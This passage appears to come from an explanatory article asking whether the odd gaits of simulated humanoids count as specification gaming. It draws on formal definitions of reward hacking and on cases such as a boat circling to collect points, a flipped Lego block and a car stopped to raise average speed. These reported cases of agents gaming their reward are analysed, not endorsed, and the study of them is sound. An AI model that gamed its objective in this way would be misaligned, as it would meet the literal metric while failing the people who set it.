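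This happened at the waist of Bora's simulated humanoid. After Bora removed the penalty on waist rotation for rough-terrain training, the waist stayed at its 45-degree limit on every step. By the usual training statistics, this policy looked better than a corrected one, with a total reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and falls in 2.8% of cases against 5.3%. Bora's remedy is to include every driven joint in the reward. In the final version, the robot receives a target angle for its waist and earns reward for matching it.

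The evidence comes from one training seed in simulation. The corrected policy also had an extra waist reward, which makes the two totals hard to compare. The argument holds only if the side effect pushes in one direction across the joint's whole range. A joint whose side effect peaks at a middle angle would settle there instead. DeepMind's humanoid had an effort penalty on every joint, but the penalty applied to torque, not posture. A joint resting against its mechanical limit may need little torque to stay there, so the penalty would not necessarily prevent this drift.

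Simple rewards still produce jerky movement in simulated humanoids with more recent software. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a standard simulated humanoid with a four-term reward for forward speed, staying up, torso height and low effort. Across eight seeds, the humanoid walked, but with high joint acceleration. The reward also encouraged a low posture with locked knees.

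Instead of writing style terms by hand, researchers can ask a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to rate how good the movement looks. Fu and colleagues found that this could favour the wrong gait. They showed about 100 clips to each of four models (two versions of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). All four tended to rate jerkier motion higher, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.82 and a mean of 0.66. The researchers suggest that the models interpret large, energetic movements as confident and small, smooth ones as stiff.

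The clips came from two policies, one much jerkier than the other, so other visible differences between the policies may account for part of the correlation. The models also barely agreed on individual clips. The finding is a good reason not to use these ratings to measure smoothness, but it does not show that jerkiness itself raised them.

Fu and colleagues also reported that joint acceleration rose by 136% when they added only the vision-language rating to the training reward. This result is harder to interpret because the system obtained a new rating every 200,000 steps and added the same amount to every step in between, whatever the robot was doing. Such a bonus changes the value of staying upright, but it cannot directly reward one gait over another.

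## Whether the odd gaits count as specification gaming

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. The humanoid's odd gaits count as specification gaming only if the researchers intended it to move naturally. Heess and colleagues did not include natural movement in the humanoid's reward, and at least some of the agents that moved strangely still crossed the obstacle courses. But the researchers also judged their agents partly by how they looked, so the label is open to dispute.

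### How later papers describe the gaits

An early complaint came from computer animation. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained simulated characters to carry out tasks while imitating recorded or hand-animated movements, including cartwheels and spinning kicks. They cited the DeepMind paper, with a link to a video, to illustrate the "severe (and sometimes humorous) artifacts" of controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning, such as peculiar gaits, extraneous upper-body motion and unrealistic posture.

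Peng and colleagues attributed part of the problem to how hard it is to write rewards for natural movement. They noted that rewards for forward progress or a steady speed often produce needless limb movement and lopsided gaits. Penalties for effort and impact discourage these faults, but they take considerable insight to design and often bring only modest improvement. This explanation places the fault in the reward, as a charge of specification gaming would, but it does not suggest that the agents failed at their task. Peng and colleagues wanted lifelike movement, so they added a reward for resembling a reference clip.

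In their 2022 work on legged robots, Escontrela and colleagues cited the paper first as evidence that reinforcement learning is highly effective for locomotion in simulation. They cited it again, together with a paper on learning rewards for Atari games, for "jerky, unnatural behaviors that may maximize the objective function" but may not suit a real robot. A high score with an unwanted result is close to the definition of specification gaming. However, Escontrela and colleagues wrote only that the behaviors "may" maximize the objective, and Heess and colleagues never showed that the odd gaits scored highest.

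Sources that explicitly call these gaits specification gaming are hard to find. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, started a public list of cases, *Specification Gaming Examples*, in 2018. A stored copy has more than 60 entries, the most recent from 2021, and none is for the DeepMind humanoid. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which Krakovna co-wrote, collects 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour and does not cite the 2017 paper either. These omissions are weak evidence against the label, because the list relies partly on submissions and the 2026 collection does not try to cover every case.

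Both catalogues do include odd gaits from other projects. The list's "Running gaits" entry comes from a 2018 paper by Kidziński and colleagues about a competition to make a simulated body with muscles run. According to the entry, the body learned "unusual gaits (hopping, pigeon jumps, diving) to increase its reward". This is the closest precedent for applying the label to DeepMind's humanoid, because the complaint is about how the body travelled. But the entry describes those gaits as increasing the reward, which Heess and colleagues did not establish for theirs.

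Many of the list's other locomotion cases are clearer failures. Simulated creatures bred for speed grew very tall and fell over, and others twitched to exploit errors in the simulated physics. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded it for speed and penalized it for triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back.

The odd gait in the 2026 collection came from an experiment by Batra and colleagues, who removed the rule that ends an episode when a humanoid's torso drops too low. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost entirely off the ground. Dharna and colleagues call this an exploit. The label is debatable because Batra and colleagues were looking for as many different gaits as possible, including ones with unusual amounts of foot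 contact. They were surprised that a gait with almost no foot contact existed, but their algorithm was designed to find that kind of variety.

### The boat race and the Lego blocks

Two standard examples of specification gaming are much clearer failures. In one, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. They assumed that a high score meant finishing the race, but the game also gives points for hitting targets along the way. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored about 20% more on average than human players.

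The other example comes from a DeepMind paper published a few months before the locomotion paper. The two papers share four authors, including Heess. A simulated robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Part of the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block over instead of lifting it. Irpan notes in his survey that the researchers eventually got the arm to stack the blocks.

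The boat did not finish the race, and the red block was not on the blue one, so both agents had clearly failed at their intended goals, regardless of style. A humanoid that reaches the end of a course with its arms flailing has done what the course required. It counts as a failure only if the manner of movement is part of the goal.

Sometimes the way a task is done is clearly part of the goal. Irpan repeats a secondhand story about a researcher who wanted a simulated robot hand to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. The reward measured how far the nail went in, and the robot punched it in with its own limbs. When the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, the robot picked it up and threw it at the nail. This is closer to the odd gaits than the boat race is, because the robot could get the right result by the wrong method. But the researcher wanted a particular method, while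 DeepMind's researchers deliberately left the method open.

### What the researchers wanted

Some of the paper's wording supports calling the odd gaits specification gaming. In the introduction, Heess and colleagues warn that optimizing a naively chosen reward can produce results the designer did not expect, particularly in tasks such as locomotion. They later describe the humanoid as "prone to exploit redundancies in the task specification". They also counted visually pleasing gaits as a success, so they evidently preferred natural movement.

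The paper's main aim is a reason not to count the odd gaits as specification gaming. The researchers kept the reward "deliberately simple and generic" to see what behaviours varied terrain could bring out, and they would have learned less about that if they had specified a natural gait.

A redundant specification allows several ways of doing the task, whereas a loophole allows a high score without doing it. The researchers' other explanation, local optima, does not involve a loophole either, because an agent stuck in a local optimum scores poorly even on the literal objective. The case against calling the 2017 gaits specification gaming is therefore stronger. The researchers were disappointed with how some gaits looked, but their stated goal was for the bodies to get past the obstacles.

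Whether an odd gait counts as specification gaming depends on the designer's purpose. The same gait from the same reward would not be the intended result for an animator, or for an engineer who needed a controller for a real robot. For example, Escontrela and colleagues used the task reward alone and got violent leg vibration that exploited inaccuracies in the simulator. The label fits this case much better than it fits DeepMind's gaits, because a controller that cannot run safely on a real robot does not achieve what they wanted.

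### How the definitions apply

Krakovna's original 2018 criterion would probably exclude most of the humanoid's gaits. She reserved the term "specification gaming" for clear hacks, not solutions that are merely suboptimal. A gait that is inefficient because training settled in a local optimum is a suboptimal solution. However, the "Running gaits" entry shows that she interpreted the criterion fairly broadly in practice.

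DeepMind's later definition of specification gaming depends on whether the behaviour achieves the intended outcome. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped Lego block at one end and Move 37 at the other. Move 37 was a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts and proved pivotal in the game. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective way to distinguish desirable solutions from undesirable ones. An ugly gait that crosses difficult terrain falls somewhere in between.

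They also point out that the purpose of the research matters. A loophole is a problem if the aim is to get a job done as intended, but if the aim is to test a learning algorithm, it doesn't matter whether the agent uses one, and finding one is even a good sign. The DeepMind locomotion work was mainly meant to test a learning algorithm.

Irpan uses a narrower meaning, in which reward hacking implies a clever solution that earns more reward than the one the designer intended. He says that poor local optima are much more common. His example of a poor local optimum is a simulated HalfCheetah that learned to move along on its back. He guesses that it first learned to fall forward, then found that a backflip earned slightly more reward, and finally found it easier to keep going upside down than to get up and run.

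Irpan bases this claim about frequency on his own experience and gives no count to support it. His explanation is reasonable for the humanoid runs that ended with lower performance, but not for those that performed equally well with different gaits.

#### When the training reward and the true reward disagree

Formal definitions make the comparison more exact by separating two rewards. The proxy reward is the one used in training, and the true reward measures what the designer actually wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), by Skalse and colleagues, calls a pair of rewards hackable if the available policies include some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

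$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi')<J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

Here $J$ is the expected total of each reward. In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the training score but makes the result worse. Suppose that $\pi$ is a natural gait, $\pi'$ is an odd one, and the designer prefers the natural gait overall. The definition then gives a different answer for each possible explanation of the odd gait:

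| Training reward of the odd gait | Likely explanation | Do the two gaits show that the reward is hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than the natural gait's | Local optimum | No, the odd gait is worse by both measures |
| Equal | Redundant reward | No, the training reward does not favour either gait |
| Higher | Reward favours the odd gait | Yes |

Only the last row matches the definition of specification gaming. Heess and colleagues suggested two causes for the odd gaits, and either would put a gait in one of the other rows.

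Their reward was nevertheless almost certainly hackable for a designer who cares about natural movement. The earlier illustrative humanoid runs calmly at 3 m/s. One that runs at 3.2 m/s while flailing its arms gains about 0.19 points per step from the extra speed and loses 0.10 for the flailing, so it scores about 0.09 higher. A designer who would give up more than 0.09 points per step to avoid the flailing would prefer the calm runner, so the reward meets the definition of hackable if the body can run both ways.

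This is a weak conclusion because it applies to so many rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree. A reward is hackable if training on it could favour an undesirable policy, whether or not a particular training run did so.

#### Comparing the gait with a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues add a starting point for the comparison. As Bora summarizes, they define reward hacking through the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under a base policy, $\pi_0$. The definition has two conditions:

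$$\operatorname{corr}_{\pi_0}(r_{\text{proxy}},r_{\text{true}})>0\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)<J_{\text{true}}(\pi_0).$$

The first condition means that the proxy is a sensible guide to the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. The second means that training on the proxy still produced a policy, $\pi$, that earns less true reward than the base policy.

Whether the humanoid's gait counts as reward hacking depends on the choice of base policy. An untrained humanoid soon falls over, so running with flailing arms is an improvement by almost any standard, and the definition does not apply. If the base policy is instead a natural walk learned from motion capture, an animator might well consider the trained gait worse. It would then count as reward hacking, provided that forward progress correlated with better movement under the original walk. DeepMind's experiments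 started from untrained networks, so the first comparison is more natural.

### What a measured case requires

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, show what it takes to demonstrate reward hacking by experiment. They used four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. For each setting they defined a true reward and proxies that differed from it in known ways, with nine proxies in total. They trained agents on the proxies and scored the agents on the true rewards. They also varied the agents' capabilities, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks.

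In one traffic task, the true reward favoured short commutes, while the proxy favoured high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a controlled car onto the highway, which slowed other drivers slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it merged. This raised the average speed because the cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered those waiting to join. However, it left the stopped car's passengers stuck and lengthened the average commute.

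The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly. A flawed proxy therefore does not always lead to reward hacking. In the traffic setting, underpenalizing lane changes lowered the true reward, but underpenalizing acceleration did not. Likewise, the lack of a posture or smoothness term in the humanoid's reward does not by itself show that training exploited the gap.

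The closest parallel to the missing posture term is in Pan and colleagues' pandemic experiment, where the proxy reward covered health and economic costs but left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept infections and average restrictions low but would have been politically unpopular. Pan and colleagues could count this as a failure because their stated true reward included political cost. Heess and colleagues stated no true reward that included natural movement, so their results cannot show the same kind of failure.

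A similar test of the humanoid would need a measure of natural movement, such as ratings from people who compare its gait with recorded human running. Researchers would combine this measure with progress along the course to form the true reward. They would then train many humanoids on the original reward, with different seeds and network sizes, and track both rewards. If the original reward kept rising while the true reward fell, the original reward would be encouraging worse movement. If movement quality varied between seeds independently of the original reward, that reward would only be underspecified.

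The researchers would need to choose the true reward before looking at the gaits. Otherwise they could call almost any surprising behaviour reward hacking by claiming they had wanted whatever it lacked. This objection applies less to the boat race, where finishing was the obvious goal. With the humanoid, one observer might care about energy use, another about symmetry and a third only about speed, so they could disagree about whether the same run was reward hacking.
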